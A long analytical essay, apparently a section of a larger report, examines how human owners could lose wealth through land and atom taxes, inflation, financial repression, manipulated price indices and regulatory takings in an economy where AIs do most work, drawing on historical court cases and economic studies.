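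Shares could let people stay where they are, but only if they own enough of them. An owner whose dividends came to 20,000 a year before the boom would need them to rise eightfold to pay 160,000 a year. Someone whose only property is a house has no dividends. A land tax, however, does not apply to the value of the building. If bare land makes up 10 of the 30 units of land and housing in the example holding, and its rental value doesn't change, an 80 per cent tax on that value takes 8 of the holding's 100 units. This is a serious loss, but the owner keeps most of the holding.

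A land tax also has a natural limit. Trammell and Patel note that if the tax on a plot is higher than the rent it can earn, nobody will want to own it, so the government will have nobody to collect from. A tax on atoms has no such limit when it applies to the human body, because people can't give up their bodies to avoid it. At 100 dollars a kilogram, someone who weighs 70 kilograms would owe 7,000 dollars a year whatever their income. This is a poll tax, which people owe just for being alive, and it could in principle rise above what any human can pay.

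But AIs would pay a tax on all matter too, since it would cover every server, robot and power station, and the owners of that equipment would probably object. The tax would threaten people more if it exempted matter in productive use. Such an exemption would sound reasonable in a tax code that already lets businesses deduct their costs, and most of the tax would then fall on humans and their homes.

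### How far courts limit taxes

Constitutions and human rights treaties protect property, but judges usually give legislatures wide discretion over taxes. Germany came close to setting a fixed limit. In 1995 its Constitutional Court stated that a wealth tax and the other taxes on the same property should together leave the owner roughly half of what the property earned. This limit, which lawyers called the half-division principle, would have ruled out taxes that consume the property itself. Germany stopped collecting its wealth tax after 1996, mainly because the court had also objected that the law valued land far below other property.

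In 2006, eleven years after it set out the half-division principle, the same court decided that the principle was not a general ceiling, and it upheld income and business taxes that together took more than half of a taxpayer's income. It still held that a tax must not be excessive and that owners must keep a meaningful benefit from what they earn. That standard would probably stop an openly confiscatory tax, but it is much less clear whether it would stop one that takes 60 or 70 per cent.

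In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a tax on severance pay violated a dismissed civil servant's right to property. Hungary had introduced the tax, set at 98 per cent of severance pay above a threshold, shortly before dismissing her. She lost about 52 per cent of her whole payment to tax, while the ordinary income tax rate was 16 per cent. The court gave weight to the fact that the burden fell on a small group of dismissed public employees, who had almost no time to prepare. It didn't rule that a rate of 98 per cent is always unlawful.

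Hungary's Constitutional Court had struck down an earlier version of the tax in 2010. Parliament responded by passing it again and restricting the court's power to review tax laws. The civil servant eventually received €11,000 from a court outside Hungary's control. The reasoning in her case would help humans more against a sudden tax on a small group than against a land tax that applied to everyone, rose by a few points each year, and fell mainly on humans because, unlike AIs, they couldn't pay it out of profits.

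### Heavy taxes that would help people

Many people may need high taxes on capital, so human owners can't simply oppose them. Trammell and Patel recommend taxing capital heavily, with higher rates on larger fortunes, to limit inequality under full automation. They would tax large inheritances especially and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. They also discuss requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. They note that if the state confiscated any required spending that wasn't made, the rule would amount to a 100 per cent tax on saving above a certain level.

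Suppose total wealth averages 1,000 units per person, because a few owners are enormously rich, and the government taxes all wealth at 2 per cent. Someone who owns 100 units pays 2. If the government divides the revenue equally among people, that owner receives 20 units back, but if it spends the revenue on data centres, the owner receives nothing. Under the same tax law, whether the owner gains or loses therefore depends on how the legislature spends the money.

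Trammell and Patel think voters may see inherited capital as less deserved than wages, so a state could tax it heavily without setting a precedent for violating other personal rights. Keen's worry about trust is a reason to doubt this, because people who have seen one surprise tax on wealth have reason to expect another. The offices that value and collect the first tax also make a second one easier. But low taxes carry risks too, because people who own nothing would need another source of income if wages disappeared.

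The design of the tax can reduce the danger. All the European levies after the Second World War that O'Donovan surveys exempted poorer households, and Japan's exempted furniture, clothes and graves. An exemption large enough to cover a home and a modest income would protect most people from a tax on great fortunes, including fortunes that AIs might one day own. The exemption would have to rise with land prices as well as average prices, or a family in an ordinary house could exceed the threshold because demand from a data centre company had raised the price of land on their street.

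## Inflation and interest controls: how savers and bondholders lost

A government can also take wealth from its creditors by repaying them in full with money that buys less than it did when they lent it. Without any new tax, inflation moves wealth from the holders of nominal claims to the people, companies and governments that owe them money.

If the 20 units of bonds and deposits in the example holding earn 3 per cent interest a year while prices rise by 8 per cent, they lose about 4.6 per cent of their buying power each year (1 − 1.03/1.08). After ten years, they have the buying power of about 12.5 units, even if the owner has reinvested all the interest and paid no tax on it. If the owner has spent the interest, 9.3 units remain.

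Lenders who expect inflation ask for more interest. If they want a real return of 2 per cent and expect prices to rise by 8 per cent, they will ask for about 10 per cent. So steady inflation doesn't ruin savers by itself. They lose if prices rise faster than they expected when they made the loan, or if the law stops them from getting the rate they would ask for.

### Germany, 1914 to 1925

Germany stopped exchanging its notes for gold in August 1914 and paid for most of the war by borrowing. The public bought nearly 100 billion marks of war bonds. After the war the government kept covering its deficits with new money. A dollar cost about 4.2 marks in 1914, 7,400 marks in December 1922 and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. By then a trillion paper marks were worth one pre-war mark, so all the war bonds together were worth about a tenth of one pre-war mark.

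Interest and dividends fell from 15 per cent of German national income before the war to 3 per cent ten years later, according to Financial History (2022). People who lived on bonds and mortgages lost their capital, and pensioners on fixed payments often became destitute. Farmers, landlords and companies that had borrowed before the inflation kept what they had bought with the loans and repaid almost nothing in real terms.

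German courts had long held that "mark equals mark", meaning that a paper mark settled a debt of one mark no matter what it could buy. In May 1923 a court in Darmstadt let a mortgage lender refuse paper marks for a loan made in gold marks. The Otago Daily Times' *German Finance* (1923) reported that the ruling struck at the basis of the whole currency system. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, abandoned the principle on 28 November 1923, about two weeks after the government introduced a new currency.

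Its ruling, *RGZ 107, 78* (available in English from the University of Texas School of Law), concerned a mortgage of 13,000 marks on land in what is now Namibia. The debt fell due in 1920, and the landowner paid 18,980 marks to cover the loan and overdue interest. The cost of living had risen tenfold since before the war, so the payment was worth about 1,900 prewar marks. The lender refused to give up the mortgage, but two lower courts sided with the landowner.

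The Reichsgericht reversed their decision. The judges reasoned that legislators had made banknotes legal tender at face value because they assumed notes would stay as good as gold coin and hadn't foreseen a collapse. The Civil Code also required debtors to act in good faith, and the judges held that good faith came first where the two rules conflicted. A borrower had to return money of the same value, not just the same number of marks. The judges refused to set a general rate. Lower courts would have to consider how much the land had risen in price, how strong the debtor's finances were, what public charges the land bore and how much rent the owner had lost through tenant protection.

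Case-by-case revaluation of millions of debts alarmed the government. In January 1924 an association of Reichsgericht judges warned it not to ban revaluation by law. In February the government fixed the rate for mortgages at 15 per cent by emergency decree. Parliament raised this to 25 per cent in July 1925, with different rates for other claims.

| Claim, per 100 marks of pre-war value | What the creditor got under the 1925 laws |
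|---|---|
| Mortgage | 25 |
| Company bond | 15, plus a share in later profits for early buyers |
| Savings bank deposit | usually 12.5 or a little more |
| Government bond held since before July 1920 | 12.5, paid by lottery over thirty years |
| Government bond bought later | 2.5, with no payments until Germany had finished paying reparations |
| Ordinary bank account | 0 |

Mortgage borrowers didn't have to repay the principal until 1932. Lenders who had accepted repayment before mid-June 1922 without reserving their rights generally got nothing more. The government was the largest debtor, and it paid its own creditors at most half the rate it imposed on landowners. The Reichsgericht upheld these laws. A creditor later sued the state, alleging that ministers had deliberately caused the inflation to benefit the state as a debtor, and lost in every court.

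Parliament also taxed owners of older houses, partly to recover what they had gained when inflation wiped out their mortgages. Some of the revenue paid for new housing, but none of it went to the lenders.

German creditors still did better than most victims of inflation, because judges were willing to set the currency law aside. But the Reichsgericht did so only because the collapse was extreme, and it accepted that the value of money varies somewhat in normal times. At 8 per cent annual inflation, prices rise tenfold in thirty years. Someone who held a bond for those thirty years would lose as large a share of the principal's real value as the lender in the Namibian case, but no single year would look like a collapse, and a court could treat the whole loss as normal.

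### The rentiers of Paris

France avoided hyperinflation, but in 1928 it restored the franc's link to gold at a fifth of the pre-war value. A pre-war government bond still paid the same number of francs.

In *The End of the Rentiers*, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2017) used Parisian estate records from 1842 to 1957 to work out how such losses affected families. They imagined an heir in the middle of the richest 1 per cent who held equal parts of real estate, government bonds and leading shares. She lived for thirty years after inheriting, saved a third of the income from her property and spent the rest. They measured her spending in years of average wages because rich Parisians spent heavily on servants.

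Before the First World War, she could spend about 34 years' wages every year, and her heirs could have done the same indefinitely. No one who inherited after that war could spend even 25, and after the Second World War the figure fell below two. Rentiers, whom the three economists define as people who leave no more than they inherited with interest, remained a steady share of Parisians, around a tenth, but they became poor.

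Between 1912 and 1947, the average estate grew about 6.5 times in francs while wages grew at least 90 times. Inflation was only one reason; wartime destruction, the Depression and new taxes also held estates down. The state took less than 5 per cent of an heir's capital income before 1914, almost 40 per cent between the wars and closer to 60 per cent after 1945. Piketty and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in capital incomes to taxes. In their own simulation, the wealth of a family that paid no tax and saved a third of its income still fell from about 42 years' wages on the eve of the war to 2.5 in 1951, and had reached only 6 by 1986. This gives reason to doubt their claim that without the taxes, the rich would have recovered their pre-war position before the Depression.

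Larudee adds two other causes, neither of which counts as a loss from inflation. The Soviet government openly defaulted in 1918 when it repudiated Russia's bonds, which French investors had bought in large amounts. Higher taxes also gave the richest families a reason to move money abroad, where French records might miss it, but these families may have remained as rich as before.

Rosenthal has since published a book on Parisian wealth with Postel-Vinay. In Caltech's *Two Hundred Years of Wealth and Inequality in Paris*, he calls the First World War the largest shock to wealth in the period they studied, but says it did not change how wealth was distributed among Parisians, because everybody lost. The losses therefore don't show up in the share of wealth held by the rich.

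Part of what happened in Paris would probably not happen again if AIs did nearly all the work. The heirs became poor by this measure partly because wages had risen much faster than prices, which made servants expensive. Automation should make most services cheaper. But a bond that pays a fixed number of francs would still lose value to inflation.

### The American gold clauses

Lenders have tried to protect themselves from inflation by tying repayment to gold. Many American bonds once contained a gold clause, which promised payment in gold dollars of the weight in force when the bond was issued, or the equivalent. In the spring of 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people to hand in their gold at 20.67 dollars an ounce. In June, Congress voided gold clauses in existing and future contracts and let debtors pay the face value in ordinary currency. The following January, Roosevelt raised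 the official price of gold to 35 dollars an ounce. A gold clause for 1,000 dollars would then have entitled the lender to 1,693 paper dollars, but the borrower had to pay only 1,000.

John Perry owned a 10,000-dollar government bond from 1918 and demanded 16,931.25 dollars for it. The Supreme Court decided his case, *Perry v. United States*, in February 1935, along with others about private debts. In a case about a railway's bonds, five of the nine justices held that people can't use a contract to put their dealings beyond Congress's power over money. In Perry's case, eight justices thought that Congress had acted unlawfully, because its power to borrow would mean little if it could cancel its promises afterwards.

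Perry still received nothing. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that Perry had to show an actual loss. The law no longer let him keep or export gold coin, so he couldn't have profited from being paid in gold, and 10,000 dollars bought no less than it had before the devaluation. Share prices rose because investors welcomed the judgment. Later that year, Congress withdrew its consent to further lawsuits of this kind.

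Hughes had a point about Perry's loss. Prices were lower in 1934 than in 1918, so bondholders repaid at face value could buy more than they could have with the money they lent. An extra 69 per cent would have been a windfall for lenders, and paying it would have bankrupted many private borrowers who had signed the same clause. But the clause also protected lenders against later inflation, and long bonds had decades to run. American consumer prices doubled between 1933 and 1951, and Congress did not allow new gold clauses until 1977.

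The case also shows how two laws can combine to leave an owner without compensation. The cancelled promise alone would have given Perry a claim for damages, but the ban on holding gold had already removed the loss he needed to prove. The same could happen with a bond that promised its owner a quantity of electricity or grain. If another law had already barred private people from reselling or exporting such goods, a court that followed Hughes might find that the owner had lost nothing by being paid in money.

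### Low interest rates from 1945 to 1980

After the Second World War, governments used a slower way to reduce their debts, called financial repression. It means rules that hold interest rates below inflation, or at least below what lenders would otherwise get, and keep savers in government debt. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2014) describes how governments capped the interest that banks could pay and stopped people from moving money abroad. They also made banks hold large reserves that usually earned nothing, and required pension funds to buy government bonds. Some taxed share dealing or banned private ownership of gold, as the United States did until the end of 1974. Savers had no better place to put their money, so they lent to the state at rates it largely set.

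Officials could be frank about this in private. In 1951 the US Treasury offered to exchange bonds that people could sell at any time for 29-year bonds that they could not sell. The Treasury official William McChesney Martin told a Federal Reserve meeting that some people would think the offer was a trick, and he agreed that it was, saying "We want to meet that head on. It is."

Measuring the loss takes some work, because a government owes many kinds of debt at different interest rates. Reinhart and Sbrancia reconstructed the debts of twelve countries year by year. They averaged the interest rates, weighting each kind of debt by its share of the total, and then adjusted for inflation. If this real rate was negative, they multiplied it by the domestic debt to find how much real value the debt had lost that year. With a debt of 100 per cent of GDP and a real rate of −3 per cent, for example,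 creditors would lose 3 per cent of GDP.

| Country, 1945–1980 | Years with a negative real rate | Average real rate, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | −0.3 |
| Sweden | 56% | −0.4 |
| United Kingdom | 67% | −1.7 |
| Italy | 56% | −4.6 |
| France | 65% | −6.6 |
| Argentina | 94% | −21.5 |

The averages for France and Italy leave out some of the worst years around the end of the war. At the British rate, someone who held a cross-section of the government's debt for all 36 years and reinvested every payment would have kept about 54 per cent of the original buying power. At the American rate, they would have kept about 90 per cent. Savers who spent their interest did much worse. In 1946 and 1947 Britain issued bonds that paid 2.5 per cent a year and that it never had to redeem. By 1974 long-term interest rates had reached about 15 per cent, which made such a bond worth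 about 17 for every 100 paid. Prices had more than tripled since the bonds were issued, so that 17 bought less than 6 would have bought then.

Governments also gain in years when the real interest rate is positive but below what a free market would have paid lenders. Nobody can observe that free-market rate, so Reinhart and Sbrancia assumed it was 1, 2 or 3 per cent in real terms. Governments' yearly saving averaged between about 1 and 5 per cent of GDP across the twelve countries. For the United States it was between 1 and 2.1 per cent, and the higher figure adds up to 76 per cent of a year's GDP over the whole period. These estimates are imprecise. In 2011 Reinhart and Sbrancia put the yearly loss from negative rates at 3 to 4 per cent of GDP for the United States and Britain, but by 2014 their figure was 2 to 3.5 per cent, and it counted only the years with negative rates.

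In most years with negative rates, savers could have seen the loss coming, but they had few lawful ways to avoid it. Prices rose much faster than people could have predicted in only 15 to 28 per cent of those years. Voters may not have noticed the loss, since financial rules and inflation are harder to follow than an income tax.

The policy had benefits. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain took over forty years to bring its debt down from 260 per cent of GDP to about 100. After the Second World War, it achieved a similar reduction in twenty years, with about the same economic growth. Taxpayers, many of whom owned no bonds, would otherwise have had to pay the difference. Systemic banking crises were also rare while the controls lasted.

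How much a government can take in this way depends on whether savers can move their money elsewhere. Argentina's real interest rate was far lower than Britain's, but its government gained only about as much relative to GDP, because people stopped holding its domestic debt and moved money abroad despite the controls. Evasion also grew in rich countries in the 1970s, as savers found loopholes and new financial firms outside the rules. AI monitoring could close many of these gaps, just as it could make a hostile tax harder to escape.

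Pension savings are the easiest to keep in government debt, because their owners usually can't withdraw them. Spain's social security reserve fund raised the share of its money in Spanish government bonds from half in 2007 to 97.5 per cent after the financial crisis. A 2010 French law turned a 37-billion-euro pension reserve from a long-term investor into a buyer of short-term French government bonds. Neither measure changed what pensioners were owed, but both made the funds depend more on the government that also controlled the rules on interest.

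### Claims linked to a price index

The usual remedy is to link payments to a price index, so that a bond or pension rises with the cost of living. The protection depends on how accurate the index is, and a delay in adjusting payments can be enough to undermine it. If prices double every month and payments follow last month's index, each payment buys half what it should. Reinhart and Sbrancia note that Brazil's very high inflation in the late 1980s and early 1990s wiped out much of its domestic debt even though the debt was indexed.

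Argentina's government interfered with its consumer price index. In early 2007 it replaced the official in charge of the index at the national statistics institute. For years afterwards the institute reported inflation of around 10 per cent or less, while private economists and some provinces found rates of 20 per cent or more. The government fined economists who published their own estimates. The principal of many government bonds rose with the official index, so understating inflation reduced what the government owed. If the index rises by 9 per cent a year and prices rise by 20 per cent, the principal of an indexed bond loses 38 per cent of its buying power in five years.

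The International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina in 2013, and a new government rebuilt the index in 2016, but bondholders got no general compensation for the inflation that the old index had left out. Argentina had also issued securities that paid out when its economy grew fast enough, and it changed how it calculated growth in a way that avoided a payment for 2013. As with Yukos, owners needed a court that the government did not control, and some of these securities were under English law. In 2023 the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay about 1.3 billion euros.

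Correcting an inflation index in good faith can also cost owners a lot of money, as in Britain. Payments on many British government bonds and company pensions rise with the Retail Prices Index (RPI). Statisticians have long agreed that its formula overstates inflation, and it lost its status as a National Statistic in 2013. In November 2020 the government and the UK Statistics Authority announced that from February 2030 the RPI will use the methods and data of another index, CPIH. CPIH has usually risen more slowly, by a little under one percentage point a year. Contracts will still refer to the RPI, but if the gap is 0.9 points, a payment will be about 16 per cent lower after twenty years than under the old method.

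The government refused to compensate bondholders. The trustees of the BT, Ford and Marks & Spencer pension schemes went to court, arguing that the Authority had no power to replace the index in this way and that ministers should have properly considered compensation. The High Court rejected the challenge in September 2022. Bondholders had no strong moral claim to keep benefiting from an error, but many had paid more for their bonds because they expected the old formula to continue.

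One protection worked for a time. Some older bonds let holders demand early repayment if a fundamental change to the index harmed them, and the Chancellor could veto such changes while those bonds were outstanding. The last of them matures in 2030, so the change begins then. Later bonds had no such clause.

### Whose purchases the index counts

An index also reflects a choice about whose spending to count. The RPI has left out pensioners who live mainly on state benefits and the richest 4 per cent of households, because their spending is unusual, while CPIH includes both groups. Both indices cover only what households buy, so servers and robots have no direct weight.

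A legislature could change this without falsifying any figures by linking pensions to the GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything a country produces for final use, including buildings and equipment for companies. If AIs and their owners came to do most of the spending, the index would mostly follow the prices of machines and computing. Food would have little weight, and land sales would have none because the economy doesn't produce land. The electricity used by a data centre would count only through the price of its services, which could keep falling while electricity became more expensive, as long as computers became more efficient.

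Suppose that food, housing and energy for people make up 5 per cent of the spending in the price index and rise in price by 10 per cent a year, while everything else becomes 1 per cent cheaper each year. The index then falls by about 0.45 per cent a year. If the weights stay the same and the state adjusts pensions exactly in line with the index, a pension of 100 shrinks to about 96 after ten years. Food, housing and energy by then cost 2.6 times as much, so the pension buys 37 per cent as much of them as it did at the start.

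A separate index for people would prevent this. American statisticians already calculate an experimental one for households with someone aged 62 or over, but Congress has not used it to adjust the state pension. Such an index would have to give enough weight to rent and food. Its users would also need assurance that nobody could replace it later, and the RPI case suggests that the contract must provide this from the start and for its full term.

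### What inflation can't reach

Even a German-style collapse would leave most of the example holding intact. It would destroy the 20 units of bonds and deposits, and the 10 units of pension claims if they had no link to prices. The other 70 units are in shares, land and housing, whose prices can rise with inflation. In the milder case of 3 per cent interest and 8 per cent inflation, the bonds and deposits lose 7.5 units of real value in ten years. Unindexed pension claims would lose about 4 more if they shrank at the same rate, leaving the owner with about 89 of the original 100 units.

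Shares protect their owners only partly, because tax can fall on gains that merely reflect inflation. If the 40 units of shares just keep up with 8 per cent inflation for ten years, their price more than doubles, and a 25 per cent tax on the gain takes 5.4 units of real value when the owner sells. Shares can also do badly during periods of inflation for other reasons. The real price of American shares, excluding dividends, fell by more than half between the mid-1960s and 1982.

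Pensioners have the least chance to protect themselves, because they can't exchange a pension for shares. People who can move their money may still do so too late, because AIs managing money for companies could sell a currency within seconds of bad news, before many human savers had heard it.

Whether AIs or the companies that run them would want inflation depends on what they owe and own. A company that had borrowed heavily at fixed rates to build data centres would gain from inflation, while lenders such as pension funds would lose. A company that held large sums in cash would want stable prices. If AIs came to advise or run a central bank, the debts of whoever they served would therefore be a better guide to the danger for human savers than any general hostility towards them.

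Land is the hardest property to take through inflation and interest controls. Inflation doesn't reduce a farm's harvest, and a farmer with a fixed-rate mortgage gains from it, as German landowners did. A legislature that wanted the farm's land or water for machines would have to tax the farm or restrict how the owner could use it.

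## Regulation that removes value and leaves the title

A rule about how owners may use their property can cost them as much as a tax. Suppose an apartment building brings in 100 units of rent a year, upkeep and property tax cost 30, and buyers want a 5 per cent return. The building is worth 1,400. If a new law caps the rent at 90, yearly income after costs falls from 70 to 60, and the price falls by 14 per cent, to 1,200. A cap of 30 leaves no income, and a buyer would pay only for the chance that the legislature repeals the law. Under a cap of 20, the owner pays 10 a year to keep the building.

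A regulatory taking is a rule that leaves the owner with title but removes so much use or value that courts may treat it as expropriation and order compensation. American judges have been trying for a century to decide how much loss qualifies.

### The American tests

The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts first applied this to land that the government had occupied or flooded, then extended it to regulation in *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922). The coal company had sold the surface of a plot in 1878 but kept the right to mine underneath, and the buyer had accepted the risk of damage. In 1921 Pennsylvania banned mining that would make houses sink, and the Mahons, who lived on the plot, sued to stop the company. Under the ban, the company still owned the coal but could no longer mine it at a profit.

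Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that forcing a company to leave coal in the ground had nearly the same effect as destroying the coal. He wrote that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking", but he gave no figure and called it a question of degree. Justice Louis Brandeis, who dissented alone, thought the state was only preventing a dangerous use. He also argued that judges should compare the loss with the value of the whole property, not just that coal. If the coal is worth 2 units and the whole property 100, the loss is 100 per cent of the coal's value but 2 per cent of the property's. In 1987 the Supreme Court moved towards Brandeis's view when it upheld a similar Pennsylvania law that kept about 2 per cent of the companies' coal in place.

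Courts now decide most disputes by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978): the economic impact of a rule, how far it interferes with reasonable expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action. New York had made Grand Central Terminal a protected landmark and then refused to let its owner build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top. The owner lost because it could go on using the station as it had for 65 years and still earn a reasonable return. The Supreme Court didn't explain how much weight each factor should have, and Justice Clarence Thomas has called the test a "standardless standard".

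The rule for a total loss is simpler. David Lucas bought two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and the state then barred him from building homes on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that an owner who loses all economically beneficial use of land is due compensation without a weighing of factors, unless older property or nuisance law already ruled out the use. South Carolina ended up buying the lots and then sold them for building, evidently because it valued the empty beach less once it had to pay for it.

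Regulators can easily avoid the rule, though. The law professor Stewart Sterk pointed out in 2004 that an owner who loses 100 per cent of a property's value gets compensation, while one who loses 95 per cent faces a balancing test that will probably not help. Brown and Merriam (2023), in *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of Lucas*, reviewed more than 1,700 state and federal cases and found that claims under the total-loss rule succeeded in only 1.6 per cent of them.

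American law protects owners much more strongly against physical access, even for a few hours, than against a rule that removes most of a property's value. California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, or about 4 per cent of the year's hours, according to NAHB's *U.S. Supreme Court Embraces Property Owner's Right to Exclude* (2021). In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), six of the nine justices held that this was a physical taking, so the three factors did not apply. Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Court Finds Fifth Amendment Taking in State Regulation Granting Access* explains that the majority left room for inspections, which governments usually require as a condition of a permit or licence.

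Some later rulings have helped owners. In 2024 the Court held unanimously that legislatures, like officials, can violate the Constitution by attaching excessive conditions to building permits (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Supreme Court Rules There Is No "Legislative Exception" to the Takings Clause*). In June 2026 it left in place a ruling that a city in the Florida Keys owed landowners money over increasingly strict zoning (Bolado, 2026, *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case*). Wolf (2026) argues in *Cornerstones and Keystones* that the present Court has been quietly overruling older takings precedents by ignoring or neutralising their key language.

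Two other decisions in 2026 went against owners. In March the Court declined to hear a case about water that the federal government had redirected. The lower court had classed the redirection as regulation, not a physical taking, and the Washington Legal Foundation's *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026) warns that this makes compensation much less likely. The foundation had backed the owner, but the success rates of regulatory claims support its warning. Farmers could face the same difficulty if a government redirected their water to power stations or data centres.

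The other decision concerns people who can't pay their property tax. Since 2023, a government that sells a home to collect unpaid tax has had to return any surplus over the debt. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the Court ruled that the surplus is based on the auction price, provided the auction is fair, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That Delinquent Taxpayers Are Not Entitled to Recover Their Property's Fair Market Value* (2026). Suppose someone owes 20,000 in land tax on a house worth 200,000, and it sells at auction for 80,000. The former owner gets 60,000 instead of 180,000. If a heavy land tax forced many households to default at once, auction prices could be lower still. The ruling covers only tax sales, as the family's lawyers stress in *Pung Decided* (2026), and governments that compulsorily purchase land must still normally pay its market value.

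### How often owners win

Krier and Sterk (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Takings*, read more than 2,000 reported decisions by state and lower federal courts from 1979 to 2012. They found that claims against regulation "almost invariably fail". Owners won 30 to 33 per cent of cases in which the government had caused damage by running something itself, such as a dam, a road or a sewer, more than three times their success rate against regulation. They also found that a fall in value was almost never enough by itself for an owner to win. The owners who won had usually lost an existing use of their property.

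Two newer counts give similar results. Blevins (2025), in *State courts struggle to apply Penn Central test to regulatory takings*, found that owners won 28 of 235 state cases decided under the three factors, or 11.9 per cent. No owner won where the court relied on economic impact alone. Blevins works for a foundation that represents owners in such lawsuits, so he has a reason to stress their losses. Thrasher (2025), in *Daunting Odds*, searched a legal database for regulatory takings cases in twelve federal appeals courts and found that owners won 24 of 366, or 6.6 per cent. The count excludes the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most large claims against the national government.

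Owners usually lose in all of these counts, which cover different courts and periods. But the rates don't give the chance that a particular rule will survive. Governments settle some strong claims or exempt the owner before a judgment, and some owners sue with weak cases because the land is worth a lot.

Krier and Sterk think that judges mostly leave it to politics to protect owners from regulation, but that they examine harm more closely when it is caused by officials who don't answer to voters. This makes sense while owners can vote out a council that ruins them. If human voters lost most of their influence, judges would be relying on a political check that no longer protected people.

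### Rent control in Vienna and Poland

Rent control can remove nearly all of a building's value without a new law each year. If the rent of 100 in the example above stays frozen while upkeep costs rise by 3 per cent a year, they exceed the rent after about 41 years, or after about 16 years if they rise by 8 per cent a year.

Austria restricted rent increases in January 1917, partly to protect soldiers' families, and kept the controls after the war while its currency collapsed. By the autumn of 1922 prices had risen more than ten-thousandfold since 1914, so a rent fixed in crowns was worth practically nothing. A new law that December let landlords charge tenants for repairs and running costs, but the rent they could keep as income remained tiny. In Vienna, rent took perhaps a fifth of a working family's income before the war and a few per cent by the mid-1920s. Landlords could rarely evict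 anyone, so they couldn't sell an empty building either.

Tenants gained most of what landlords lost. Low land prices also helped the city buy sites, and by 1934 it had built more than 60,000 homes. It paid for them with taxes that fell most heavily on luxuries and expensive housing. As in Germany, inflation had wiped out old mortgages, so landlords who had borrowed heavily lost less. Anyone who had retired on the rents of a debt-free building still held the title but had almost no income.

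Poland kept rents low under communism and continued to do so afterwards. This affected around 100,000 landlords and benefited between 600,000 and 900,000 tenants. Controlled rents covered about 30 per cent of upkeep before 1994 and 60 per cent later, according to Quimbee's *Hutten-Czapska v. Poland*, a summary for law students. At 60 per cent, the owner of the example building would collect 18 units a year and spend 30 on upkeep.

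In *Hutten-Czapska v. Poland* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland had violated the property rights of Maria Hutten-Czapska, who owned a house in Gdynia, because the law kept rents too low and gave landlords no way to recover their losses on upkeep. The court asks whether a rule strikes a "fair balance" between the general interest and the owner's rights. It ordered Poland to change its law for all landlords. Hutten-Czapska received €30,000 for non-financial harm and €22,500 for costs, according to MaltaToday (2008), and later reached a settlement with the government.

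The judges treated the rent law as a control on the use of property, which doesn't usually entitle the owner to compensation at full market value. They accepted that landlords should be able to make some profit, but set no minimum. A rent cap of 35 would cover the example building's upkeep and still reduce its price from 1,400 to 100. European judges might well strike down such a cap, since they ruled against Malta in 2009 over a rent far below the market rate. But an owner would have to wait years for the ruling, and could not know what profit the judges would consider enough.

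### Foreign investors and indirect expropriation

Many investment treaties also let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration. The arbitrators can order compensation for indirect expropriation, which means measures that destroy most of an investment's value but leave the investor with the title.

Metalclad, an American company, won such a case against Mexico in 2000. It had bought a site for a hazardous waste landfill, and federal officials had assured it that it had the necessary permits. After Metalclad built the landfill, the municipality refused a construction permit. The state governor later made the area a nature reserve for rare cacti, which permanently barred the landfill. The arbitrators awarded Metalclad about $16.7 million. They held that a government could expropriate property by interfering with the owner's expected benefit from it, even if the government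 gained nothing. A Canadian court later rejected part of their reasoning but let the finding of expropriation stand because of the nature reserve.

Philip Morris lost an arbitration case against Uruguay in 2016. Uruguay had required health warnings on 80 per cent of the front and back of cigarette packs and allowed only one version of each brand, so the company had to withdraw seven of its thirteen products. The arbitrators found that the company's business had kept most of its value and that Uruguay had made the rules in good faith to protect health. They ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

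Metalclad had relied on specific promises and could no longer use its landfill at all, whereas Philip Morris faced a general rule and could keep selling cigarettes. Owners burdened by a general rule about safety or energy would be in a position more like Philip Morris's. Under many newer treaties, such rules count as expropriation only in rare circumstances. People also can't normally bring a treaty claim against their own government, as ordinary Russian shareholders in Yukos found.

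### Neutral rules that only machines could meet

The hypothetical rules in the following table would apply to both people and AIs but burden mainly people. The outcomes are guesses based on current American law.

| Hypothetical rule | Likely result for human owners |
|---|---|
| Only drivers with a machine's accident rate may use public roads | No compensation, since a car can still be sold and a driving licence is not normally treated as property |
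| Company directors must pass a test that only AIs pass | Probably no compensation, since owners keep their shares and dividends |
| A district may contain only power plants and computing, and existing homes must close | Some chance of compensation, unless the land's price has risen |
| Land must stay empty in case a power line needs it | Compensation if the owner permanently loses all use |
| Maintenance robots may cross private gardens | Compensation, though perhaps a small sum |
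| Private plants may release more heat and pollution | Almost certainly no compensation |

Company law generally requires at least one human on the board, so it would have to change before the test for directors could exclude all humans. After that, the founder of a family firm could own all of it and have no lawful way to run it. The firm might even earn more under an AI board, in which case judges would find no financial loss. But the founder would depend on managers whose decisions no human was qualified to overrule.

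Zoning raises a similar problem. Suppose a family's plot is worth 200,000 as a place to live, and a new zone bans homes but allows data centres, raising the plot's value to 800,000. Krier and Sterk found that claims against rules that end an existing use, as this ban does, succeed more often than most. But the family has gained 600,000 on paper, so it would struggle to prove an economic loss. As with the land tax, that gain is little use if land has become expensive everywhere. European human rights law protects a person's home regardless of its price, which might help the family more, but governments can still override that right for a good enough reason.

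The looser pollution limit would be the hardest to challenge, because it doesn't restrict what homeowners can do or let anyone onto their land. Krier and Sterk report that courts generally don't hold a government responsible for harm from private development that it has approved. But in 1914 the Supreme Court ordered a railway company to compensate a man whose house stood beside a tunnel vent that blew smoke and gas at it. The judges contrasted his case with the ordinary smoke that everyone near a railway has to put up with. So a data centre that blew hot air at one house might have to compensate its owner, but thousands of data centres that made a whole region uncomfortable might not have to compensate anyone.

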